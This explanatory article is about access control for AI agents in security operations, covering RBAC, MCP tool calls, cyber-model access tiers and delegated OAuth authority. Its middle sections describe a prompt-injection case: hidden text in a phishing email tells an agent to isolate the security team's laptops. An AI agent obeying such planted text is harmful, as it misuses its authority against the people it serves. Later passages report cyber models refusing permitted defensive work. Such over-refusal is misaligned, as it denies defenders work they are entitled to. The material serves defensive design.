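# Role-Based Access Control for AI Tools in Security Operations

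## Security operations, AI agents and the basics of access control

Role-based access control (RBAC) is a way of deciding who may do what on a computer system. An administrator assigns permissions to roles such as "analyst" or "payroll clerk", and people get permissions only by holding a role. Organisations have managed their employees' access this way for decades. Security teams now also have to apply it to AI agents, in which a language model chooses and calls outside tools to complete a task. Such an agent may be able to read a company's mail, search its logs or disconnect a laptop from the network.

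Security operations is the work of detecting, investigating and responding to attacks on an organisation, and of testing its defences. Software monitors email, devices and sign-ins, and raises an alert when something looks wrong. An analyst triages the alert, which means deciding whether it is a false alarm and how urgent it is. If the alert is real, the team searches logs to find out which accounts and machines the attacker has reached. It then contains the attack, for example by isolating a device from the network or disabling an account. Other specialists attack the organisation's systems, with its consent, to find weaknesses before an intruder does.

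Vendors already sell agents for the triage stage. Microsoft introduced its Phishing Triage Agent in March 2025 and made it generally available later that year. The agent classifies emails that employees report, closes the false alarms and passes malicious cases to people. Its successor, the Security Alert Triage Agent, also handles cloud alerts and, in preview, identity alerts. Microsoft says the identity alerts include those for accounts compromised after a password spray, an attack that tries a few common passwords on many accounts.

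These products began with modest powers. Microsoft notes that none of the six security agents in an early set takes an action that a customer cannot reverse. Three of them change the status of alerts or incidents, and another assembles a group of software patches but does not install them. An agent limited in this way can do little damage, but it also cannot stop an attacker who has already broken in.

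### How an agent acts

Without tools, a language model produces only text. It can suggest steps, but the user has to carry them out one at a time, and the model gets incomplete information about the results, as Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*.

Tools change this by means of a loop. The program that runs the model, known as the host, gives it a task and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then makes another call or finishes. A request to isolate a laptop might contain the following:

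```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "isolate_device",
    "arguments": { "device_id": "LT-2231" }
  }
}
```

Nothing happens to the laptop until software acts on those lines, so a check can stop the call before then. The component that allows or blocks the call is the enforcement point. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, builds its analysis around this component. In its account, the model only proposes an action, and the surrounding system must establish who is asking, decide whether to allow the action, enforce the decision and keep a record. The review regards models as unreliable rather than malicious, and considers that reason enough not to treat a model's choice of tool as permission to use it.

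The message above follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside systems. The AI application, called the host, runs one client for each server it connects to, and each server offers a set of tools. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool use, a client sends a `tools/list` request to find out which tools a server offers. The server returns each tool's name, description and input schema. The client passes these to the model, and when the model selects a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request.

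The MCP specification covers how tool calls are sent in much more detail than who may make them. It requires servers to validate inputs and "implement proper access controls", but an organisation has to supply its own roles and rules. A server may show different callers different tools, depending on the authorisation in each request. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but a host can run without this safeguard.

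The standard has spread quickly. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main development kits when they announced the July 2026 version. That version puts the tool's name in a header of each web request, so a gateway between agent and server can authorise the call without reading the message body. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

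### A phishing alert

Suppose an employee reports a suspicious email, and the report raises a phishing alert. The email links to a fake sign-in page where the employee has already typed a password, so the attacker now controls a working account. Nobody on the security team knows this yet.

Ana, a junior analyst, is on duty. Ben, a senior responder, has all of Ana's permissions and two more. The team also runs an AI agent with its own role.

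| Permission | Ana | Ben | Agent's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read alerts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read reported mail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Query sign-in logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classify alerts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Isolate devices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disable accounts | No | Yes | No |

The agent has its own set of permissions, not a reduced version of Ana's or Ben's. Unlike Ana, it can isolate a laptop, but it cannot mark an alert as a false alarm, which she does all day. Only Ben can disable the stolen account to shut the attacker out.

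### Roles, permissions and sessions

RBAC developed in response to two older schemes. The best-known American security criteria at the time came from the Department of Defense and recognised both. Mandatory control compares a document's classification with the reader's clearance, while discretionary control lets people who have access to a file pass that access on. *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992) came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Ferraiolo and Kuhn argued that discretionary control was a poor fit for many companies and civilian agencies, because the organisation owns the data and a person's job determines access. For instance, a hospital lets a doctor prescribe medicine, but the doctor may not pass that power on to a nurse.

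Ferraiolo and Kuhn reduced the scheme to three rules. A subject, meaning a user or a program acting for one, can carry out an operation only if it has an active role, an administrator has authorised it for that role, and the role includes the operation. Meeting all three conditions is necessary but not sufficient. Ferraiolo and Kuhn deliberately allowed for further restrictions, so a trainee can hold the Supervisor role but be confined to part of it. An agent's role likewise sets an outer boundary, and other limits can shrink its effective permissions, which are what it can actually do in a given run.

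Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, put the scheme into set notation. Their base model has users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S, and two relations connect them:

- UA ⊆ U × R, the user assignment, records which users hold which roles.
- PA ⊆ P × R, the permission assignment, records which permissions belong to which roles.

Both relations are many-to-many. A session s belongs to one user, user(s), who activates some subset of the roles that UA gives them, written roles(s). The permissions available in the session are the union over those active roles:

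permissions(s) = ⋃ { p : (p, r) ∈ PA }, taken over every r ∈ roles(s)

In the security team example, the Analyst role has the four permissions in Ana's column, and the Responder role has "isolate devices" and "disable accounts". Ben holds both roles. When both are active, he has the permissions of both, six in total. When only Analyst is active, he has four and cannot accidentally lock a colleague out during routine triage. Sandhu and colleagues say this feature helps keep privileges small, because someone with a powerful role can leave it switched off until they need it.

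In the base RBAC model, the user decides which roles to activate. That is reasonable for Ben but risky for an agent, because a model that selects its own roles can select the most powerful ones available. The software around the model should make that choice. Agents can still be users in RBAC. Sandhu and colleagues treated users as human beings for simplicity, but noted that the concept extends to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots".

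A fuller version of the model adds a role hierarchy, a partial order on R in which senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones. If Responder is senior to Analyst, Ben needs only the Responder role, and the union of permissions for his session also includes those assigned to every role below it. The agent's role and Analyst each have one permission the other lacks, so neither can inherit from the other. Responder could be senior to both, since Ben's six permissions include all four of the agent's.

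Another extension adds constraints that rule out certain configurations. The most familiar constraint makes two roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody can hold both. This is one way to enforce separation of duties, the principle that no single person or agent should control every step of a sensitive task. Ferraiolo and Kuhn used payments to distinguish static from dynamic separation. A static rule bars anyone who can initiate payments from also authorising them, while a dynamic rule lets one person do both, but never for the same payment. The dynamic rule is more flexible but harder to enforce, because the system must check the individual's identity as well as the role.

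These constraints depend on each person having only one user identifier. Sandhu and colleagues warned that separation breaks down when one person has two, because the system then counts that person as two people. If Ana can work under her own account and also direct an agent that has a separate account, she comes close to having a second identifier.

They also placed sequences of operations outside RBAC's scope. The relation PA can record that the agent may read reported mail and isolate devices, but not that it may isolate a device only after finding a suspicious sign-in. A team that wants such a rule has to add another control.

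### Rules over attributes and relationships

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides each request by rules over attributes of the requester, the object, the action and the circumstances. In RBAC, the agent's right to isolate devices is a single entry in PA and covers every device in the company, the finance director's laptop and the main mail server included. An ABAC rule can be narrower:

`permit isolate_device if requester.role = "agent" and device.type = "laptop" and alert.severity = "high"`

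The role is still used here, but as one attribute among several. To get the same effect from roles alone, an administrator would have to define a separate permission for each kind of device and each level of severity, and then create roles to hold the combinations. With many such distinctions, the number of roles can become unmanageable, a problem known as role explosion. ABAC, however, depends on accurate data. If someone has recorded a server as a laptop, an agent allowed to act on laptops could act on that server too. ABAC is also harder to review. Sandhu and colleagues held that a role should make it about equally easy to see who holds it and what it permits, whereas with ABAC an auditor may have to evaluate many rules against current data to learn what one agent can do.

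Relationship-based access control grants access according to how the requester and the object are connected. The system stores facts such as "Ben is assigned to incident 52" and "laptop LT-2231 belongs to incident 52", and a rule follows the links between them:

`permit isolate_device if requester is assigned_to an incident and device belongs_to the same incident`

Relationship-based access control suits incident work because responsibilities shift from hour to hour. When Ben hands the incident to a colleague, one stored fact changes and he loses access to the laptop, with no edit to any role. The record of relationships is the weak point, because anyone who can add a device to an incident can widen the access of everyone assigned to it. The schemes also combine well, with roles setting the broad limits of a job and attributes or relationships deciding individual cases.

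### Least privilege, complete mediation and two ways to misuse authority

Whatever scheme a team picks, the usual standard for judging the result is least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. It predates RBAC by almost two decades. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) included it among eight design principles in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the opening part of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Least privilege mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also helps investigators, because fewer programs could have been responsible when someone misuses a privilege.

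Complete mediation, from the same list, requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the requester's authority may have changed since. For an agent, this means checking each tool call as well as the login at the start of a run. These checks are needed even if the system hides forbidden tools from the agent's list, because MCP clients can cache tool lists and the agent's copy may still include a tool that an administrator withdrew a minute ago.

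An agent can pass all of these checks and still use its authority for the wrong party. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), told the "nearly true story" of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it even though the user had no permission to write to it. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file.

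A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The agent in the phishing case could easily become one. Ana is not allowed to isolate devices, but if she asks the agent to isolate a laptop and it does so under its own role, she gains a power that the company withheld from her.

Prompt injection lets an outsider do something similar. The outsider places text in material that an agent reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. Agents that triage email are exposed to this because their job is to read mail that attackers have written. A phishing email might contain an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any AI system that processes the message to isolate the security team's laptops. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on untrusted content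 with the authority of the person it serves. The agent's role offers no protection in the phishing example, because the role allows it to isolate devices.

### Who may use the tool, and what the tool may do

"Access control for AI tools" covers two separate decisions. The first is who may use the tool. AI companies make part of this decision, and some reserve their most capable cyber models for verified professionals. The employer makes the rest by deciding which employees may run the agent and which may configure it. For example, Microsoft allows only holders of the Security Administrator role to set up, pause or remove its Phishing Triage Agent.

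The employer also has to decide who may correct the agent. The agents that Microsoft describes store analysts' feedback and apply it in later runs. For example, an analyst might tell the phishing agent that mail from a certain domain is harmless because it comes from a training vendor. An administrator therefore chooses whose feedback the agent accepts, to keep mistaken or malicious entries out of its memory. Anyone the administrator chooses can influence how the agent treats future emails, regardless of their own permission to classify alerts.

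The other decision concerns the tool: which data it may read, which actions it may take, and whose authority it acts under. A company could carefully vet every analyst who uses the agent and still, to save trouble during installation, run the agent under an administrator's account. Ana could then disable any account in the company by asking the agent to do it, and an attacker could do the same by putting instructions in an email that the agent reads.

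## Who may use cyber-capable AI models

The company that supplies the model decides how much security help Ana's employer gets before the employer can decide what its agent may do. An engineer who wants to confirm that a patch works and an attacker looking for unpatched servers may send identical requests for code that exploits the flaw. AI companies cannot tell the two apart by the wording, so they also consider who is asking and what work that person has permission to do.

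According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cyber work by default, but it relaxes those blocks for customers it has vetted.

Automated filters called classifiers screen the model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. The model's training also makes it decline some requests that the filters let through. Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes a coding session in which a classifier stopped Claude Opus 5.5 mid-answer and a weaker model took over. Anthropic's classifiers cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a user can trigger one without typing anything suspicious. Security teams are likely to run into this often because they work with phishing emails and malware samples.

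### OpenAI: from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Gend's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes it as a programme based on identity and trust, with baseline safeguards for all users and extra capabilities for defenders who qualify. By May the programme had three levels, which the company laid out in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026):

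- GPT-5.5 by default had standard safeguards and served general users and developers.
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access had looser filters for verified defenders. It covered code review, malware analysis, writing detection rules and checking patches.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, a limited preview, was the most permissive. It served penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system with the owner's consent, and red teaming, in which they imitate a real attacker's whole campaign.

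OpenAI published examples of how its models responded to the same request at different access levels. In one example, the user asked for a working demonstration of a published vulnerability, with documentation. The default model either triggered a warning or declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the demonstration. In another example, the user asked for the exploit to be run against a live address. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered to help check the user's own systems, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack workflow and confirmed that it worked on a local test service.

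OpenAI trained the Cyber preview mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the access levels differed more in permission than in capability. Even for approved defenders, the safeguards still blocked credential theft, stealth, persistence (keeping a hidden foothold in a system), malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems.

In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models without the filters that normally screen their security requests. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trains specifically for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

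OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits and bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests because the general model itself refused nearly all of them. The test contains only the kind of request that OpenAI reserves for Red, so it provides little evidence about the malware analysis and incident response that Blue is meant for. It also doesn't account for whether the person making a request had permission.

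OpenAI has tightened access as its models have improved. GPT-5.6-Cyber reached only "High" on the company's own scale of dangerous capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. OpenAI rated it "Critical", one level higher, and released it first to a select group of Red customers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The model's training also aims to keep it within the scope a researcher sets, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

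On 1 December OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Cyber would soon be available on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase already uses OpenAI's cyber models there for red teaming and penetration testing.

What a tier unlocks now depends on the model. The help page on which OpenAI sets out its rules gives these combinations, among others:

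| Model | No tier | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Blue has become less valuable with the newer general models. Blue customers who choose GPT-6.2 Astra get the same safeguards as the public, and must use an older model or seek Red approval to get fewer refusals. On GPT-6 Astra, Blue users get fewer refusals only if their organisation also holds Red approval. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red.

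### Anthropic: from Glasswing to the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reported the launch of Project Glasswing on 7 April. The project gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the purpose was to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers could get similar models.

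Roughly 50 partners took part in Project Glasswing at first. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It chose organisations whose software would do great harm if it failed, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A separate Cyber Verification Program served ordinary security professionals. In its original form, Anthropic offered it free, by application, with one level of reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October the company merged the two efforts into a single programme with three tiers. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

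| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, detection rules, validating vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 |

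All three tiers of Anthropic's programme include the same models: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later versions. Higher tiers relax the safeguards further. In OpenAI's programme, higher tiers also give access to models that lower tiers cannot use.

Some uses stay off limits in every tier. Anthropic's list includes mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic (2026) also ruled out ransomware development, whatever the user's status, in a letter to an approved user in September, before the programme expanded.

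Higher tiers require more evidence from applicants. For Defense Access, an organisation must prove its identity, describe its security work and attest to basic account protections. An in-house red team must name its leader, show that the company has a real security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also supply professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report. A penetration testing firm can instead rely on a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a vulnerability.

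Applicants for the Specialized tier must identify the work that Red Team Access does not allow. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify. Anthropic and the US government review each organisation together. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that existing Glasswing members would move into this tier.

Approval normally covers only an organisation's own code and systems. A security firm that wants to use the models for clients needs a second approval for each service. Under the managed service option, the firm's staff operate the model, and the client receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed.

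### How the two schemes compare

Both companies verify the customer, impose security rules on its accounts and watch how it uses the models. Their rules differ most on data retention and on access through other companies' platforms. The OpenAI column below draws on the company's help page and its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
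| Verification | Identity or business check, then a review of eligibility; separate approval for Red and for GPT-6 Cyber | Photo ID for individuals, registration details for organisations; proof of testing work for Red Team; US government involved for Specialized |
| Account security | Hardware keys for individuals; single sign-on for Red; approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber's API by default | Multi-factor sign-in and short-lived API keys for Defense; higher tiers add controlled devices, background checks and limits on outbound traffic |
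| Data retention | Zero retention needs a separate request; GPT-6 Cyber projects that have it generally need an extra safety-processing setup | Required by default; some organisations have exemptions |
| Monitoring | Misuse monitoring and restrictions to approved uses | Automated flags, with human review by default |
| Third-party platforms | Amazon Bedrock, with OpenAI's approval; customers may not pass access on | Major cloud platforms, with limits on Bedrock; some outside coding tools, but not for Specialized |

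LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) says that specialists in Anthropic's programme accept closer monitoring in return for models without the usual filters. This monitoring can be awkward for incident responders, whose prompts may contain a victim's private mail or details of an unfixed flaw. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the retained data in cloud storage they control.

For now, Anthropic offers the programme on Bedrock only to organisations with a retention exemption, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. Outside tools can add their own administrative controls. In the coding tool Cursor, an enterprise configures Anthropic's reduced safeguards separately for each group of users, according to documentation reproduced in Tech Dev Notes (2026).

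### The tier as a role

In RBAC terms, an access tier is a role, and its permissions are the kinds of help the model may give, such as explaining how malware works, validating an exploit or attacking a live system. The AI company approves an organisation, and the organisation's administrator then assigns users to the tier. The administrator attaches the tier to a custom role on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, or to a workspace in its developer console. OpenAI leaves its Daybreak controls off until an owner enables them for a role or an API project.

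OpenAI's scheme also has a counterpart to the RBAC session. An approved user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has to switch Daybreak on before making a request, and standard safeguards apply while the switch is off. Reduced refusals therefore depend on several conditions at once:

`reduced_refusals if organisation.tier covers model and user.role has daybreak and request.daybreak = "on"`

Ben can leave the switch off during routine triage and turn it on to analyze a suspicious attachment, much as he activates the Responder role only when he needs it.

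Access tiers for cyber-capable models differ from role-based access control in how permissions are checked. When an agent asks to isolate a laptop, the system looks up whether the agent's role includes that operation and gets a definite answer. No such lookup exists for "malware analysis", so a classifier or the model has to judge whether a request belongs to that kind of work, and can wrongly allow or block it. Anthropic tells approved users to expect some blocks on work that their tier allows.

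Least privilege still applies when a company assigns tiers. Anthropic advises customers to treat each grant as privileged access: Red Team for penetration testers, Defense for the rest of the security team and others who do security work, and nothing for everyone else. Customers on its Team plan cannot follow this advice, because access covers every user in the organisation. If Ana's company bought that plan, a payroll clerk would get the same reduced safeguards as Ben. In the developer console, Anthropic strictly enforces the user limits on the two higher tiers. Every administrator counts towards the limit, and a company that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it removes the extra users.

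A company can also give users a model's results without giving them direct access to it. Since August, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, have been able to run scans with Mythos 5. Their role in effect permits one narrow operation. A user picks a code repository and receives a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access, which lets a malicious user try to steer the model.

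Ana may not need an access tier for the phishing alert, because Anthropic says its general models can triage security alerts. Analysing a malicious attachment would fall under Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. Neither tier would let her isolate a laptop, because her employer's systems grant that permission, not the model's supplier.

### Refusals and delays

Defenders complain that the restrictions block them too. Claude blocked a researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) in the morning, and the researcher had approval by the afternoon. Van de Meer also applied on the day of the interrupted session. Both cases concern the earlier, single-level programme, and neither shows how long a typical applicant waits.

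Anthropic now aims to decide Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though it says high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Even two days is too long for a team that discovers it needs access during an intrusion, so it makes sense to apply before an incident.

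Approved users also encounter refusals. Anthropic's September letter told one of them to check the account and the scope of the work, then report the block through a form for false positives. OpenAI asks customers to send its support staff the exact message and details of the request. OpenAI also responded with training after researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing them. The rise from 57.3% to 95.0% on its test was partly a response to that complaint, but only customers with Red access received the improvement.

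### Private companies as gatekeepers

The schemes also give two companies considerable power over who can defend themselves with the best tools. Under the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company can turn away an organisation whose main business is not defence, whose identity it cannot confirm, or whose government might be able to compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application. Because the US government is involved in Specialized Access, testers of a foreign power grid depend partly on Washington for access.

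OpenAI has presented itself as more open than Anthropic. Its cybersecurity action plan lists "democratizing cyber defense" as the first of five pillars, and CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* contrasted its approach with Anthropic's tight control over Mythos. In practice, the two companies' access policies have become more similar. AppSec Santa noted that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April, two weeks after Anthropic's verification programme began. Anthropic has since opened Mythos to individual researchers through Defense Access, while OpenAI reserves its cyber models for approved businesses, with a few exceptions.

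The published admission figures are small. Glasswing had about 200 organisations after its June expansion, and CyberMaterial reported that month that OpenAI had limited an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to about 30 partners. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Both companies say they intend to widen access, and the October expansion was a real step towards that, but they will struggle to reach that number by examining applicants one by one.

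A company's access controls also cannot cover models that other people run. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it on their own computer, with no account for a company to verify or suspend. Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Once attackers have an equivalent model, denying defenders access does not protect anyone.

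The companies' best reply is that even a temporary lead is useful. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal, and Anthropic considers this an undercount because it surveyed only some partners. However, a known flaw remains open to attack until defenders install a fix, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking, disclosing and patching flaws has become the bottleneck. The value of the lead therefore depends on how many patches defenders install before it runs out.

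### Stolen accounts and unauthorised tasks

Verifying a user for cyber-capable models makes that user's account more attractive to attackers. In the phishing case, the attacker already has an employee's password. If that employee's access tier included a cyber-capable model, the attacker could try to use the model to plan the rest of the intrusion.

The account-security rules guard against phishing. A hardware security key responds only to the genuine site, so a fake sign-in page cannot capture a usable login. OpenAI has required these keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant sign-in for its two higher tiers and will extend the rule to Defense Access on 15 December.

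API keys, the secret strings that programs use instead of signing in, need separate rules because a thief can copy them. Anthropic currently makes Defense customers replace their keys every seven days and will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved network addresses, so a stolen key doesn't work from anywhere else.

Anthropic relies on organisations to attest that they have many of these protections. These protections also do little against a dishonest employee with a genuine login or an intruder who controls an approved laptop. For those cases the companies depend on monitoring, which may catch misuse only after the model has answered.

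Approval establishes that an organisation does security work, not that it has permission for a particular test, so even an honest, well-protected customer can request something it has no right to do. A red team tells Anthropic that it gets every test authorised in advance, but Anthropic's rules do not require it to attach that authorisation to each request. In OpenAI's May example, the prompt included a live address but no evidence that the user could lawfully attack it, and GPT-5.5-Cyber still built the workflow. OpenAI wrote in the same post that broader access would require more confidence about "what systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorized".

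Until then, the customer has to do much of this work. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to specify which systems and actions they have authorised and to enforce those limits through the agent's permission settings. If Ben's company hires out its testers, the same tier covers a request to attack a client's mail server and a request to attack a stranger's, and only the company's records show which server it has permission to attack.

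## Whose authority an AI agent acts with

Ana asks the agent to find out who else received the phishing email, and the agent sends a request to the mail server. Before answering, the server checks Ana's permissions if the agent signed in with her account, or the agent's permissions if it used its own. The request can also identify both Ana and the agent, so that the server can check both sets of permissions.

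Microsoft wrote in July 2026 that teams consistently fail to establish whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mix of the two. Teams tend to discover this during an incident, when investigators need to know who authorised an action.

### Borrowed accounts

The quickest way to start is to lend the agent a person's account. Ana gives it her password, or runs it on her own computer while she is signed in. The mail server then treats the agent's requests as Ana's and applies her permissions. This stops the agent from doing anything she could not do herself, but it also gives the agent all her permissions, including the right to dismiss an alert as a false alarm, which the company left out of the agent's role.

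On paper, Ana is accountable for all of it. If the agent wrongly closes an alert, the log shows that she closed it, and she may have no way to prove otherwise. *Back to the Future*, by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes lending credentials to agents as a common pattern that creates "accountability gaps". An intrusion makes those gaps worse. If the employee who fell for the phishing email had also lent that account to an agent, the sign-in logs would show the employee, the agent and the attacker under one name.

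### An account for the agent

An agent identity is an account that belongs to the agent, with its own credentials, roles and named owner. When `triage-agent` sends a request to the mail server, the server checks that account's role. The owner answers for what the agent does, and the company can suspend the account without locking out an employee. Microsoft advises giving each agent a dedicated identity with a documented purpose, because agents that share a secret are hard to tell apart and their access is hard to revoke.

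Companies have long created accounts for software such as backup programs. Surapani and colleagues point out that these programs work on predefined resources, while an agent chooses its tools as it runs. An agent's access can grow without any change to its code, for instance when an administrator connects a new tool, so they recommend new approval whenever that happens.

The drawback is that the request does not show who asked for it, so the agent can become a confused deputy and isolate a laptop for Ana. Surapani and colleagues found the same problem on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, where services can check the agent's identity but do not receive the permission limits of the person it is acting for.

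### Acting on behalf of a named person

Delegated authority is permission that an agent exercises for the person who invoked it. It is usually granted through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply OAuth to agents. It is a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

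Ana signs in to the company's authorisation server through her browser and approves the access that the agent wants. The server sends the agent a code. The agent proves its own identity and trades the code for an access token, a signed pass that it presents to the mail server. A simplified token might contain the following:

```json
{
  "client_id": "triage-agent",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "mail-server",
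  "scope": "mail.read"
}
```

The `client_id` field identifies the agent, `sub` the person it acts for, `aud` the system that should accept the token, and `scope` the access that Ana approved. The draft requires the mail server to consider both the agent and the person when deciding whether to allow a request. It also bars the language model from access to the agent's credentials, so that text in an email cannot make the model reveal them.

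Ana is now responsible for the request, and the agent's owner is responsible for how the agent works. This arrangement fails if a target system checks only one of these two identities. A server that ignores `sub` treats the request as the agent's own, so Ana can again isolate laptops through the agent. A server that ignores `client_id` gives the agent all of Ana's permissions within the token's scope.

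### Combining the limits

With both names in the request, the company can hold the agent to the permissions that it and Ana share. Two other limits can narrow them further. The operator, meaning the organisation that deploys the agent, may set rules for every run, and the task may need only part of what remains. An action has to fall within all four:

effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ operator policy ∩ task scope

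The symbol ∩ means intersection, which contains only the items that appear in every set. The table shows the results for Ana, Ben and an overnight run that no person requested, when the operator policy and the task allow everything in the agent's role.

| Permission | Ana through the agent | Ben through the agent | Overnight run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read alerts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read reported mail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
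| Query sign-in logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classify alerts | No | No | No |
| Isolate devices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disable accounts | No | No | No |

Ana gets three permissions. She can still classify alerts herself, but the agent cannot do it for her, and she can no longer use the agent to isolate a laptop. Ben gets four. His own role lets him disable accounts, but the agent's role does not, so he has to shut the attacker out of the stolen account by hand.

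The rule guards against Ana better than it guards against an attacker who targets Ben. Suppose Ben asks the agent to read the phishing email, which contains hidden text telling the model to isolate the security team's laptops. Ben's permissions, the agent's role and the operator policy all allow that action, so only the task scope can stop it. Reading an email requires no power over devices, so a scope that fits the task would leave Ben with the same three permissions as Ana.

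Task scope is also the hardest limit to write down. Software cannot check a tool call against a goal such as "triage these tickets". Surapani and colleagues argue for an "authorization envelope", a record of the operations, objects, recipients, time window and further delegation that the task permits. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry these details in structured form, but something still has to derive them from Ana's request. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues does not cover that step. If a language model does it, an attacker who can influence the prompt may obtain a wider envelope than Ana intended. A team can avoid this by writing fixed scopes in advance for its common tasks, but it loses some flexibility.

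### Runs that nobody starts

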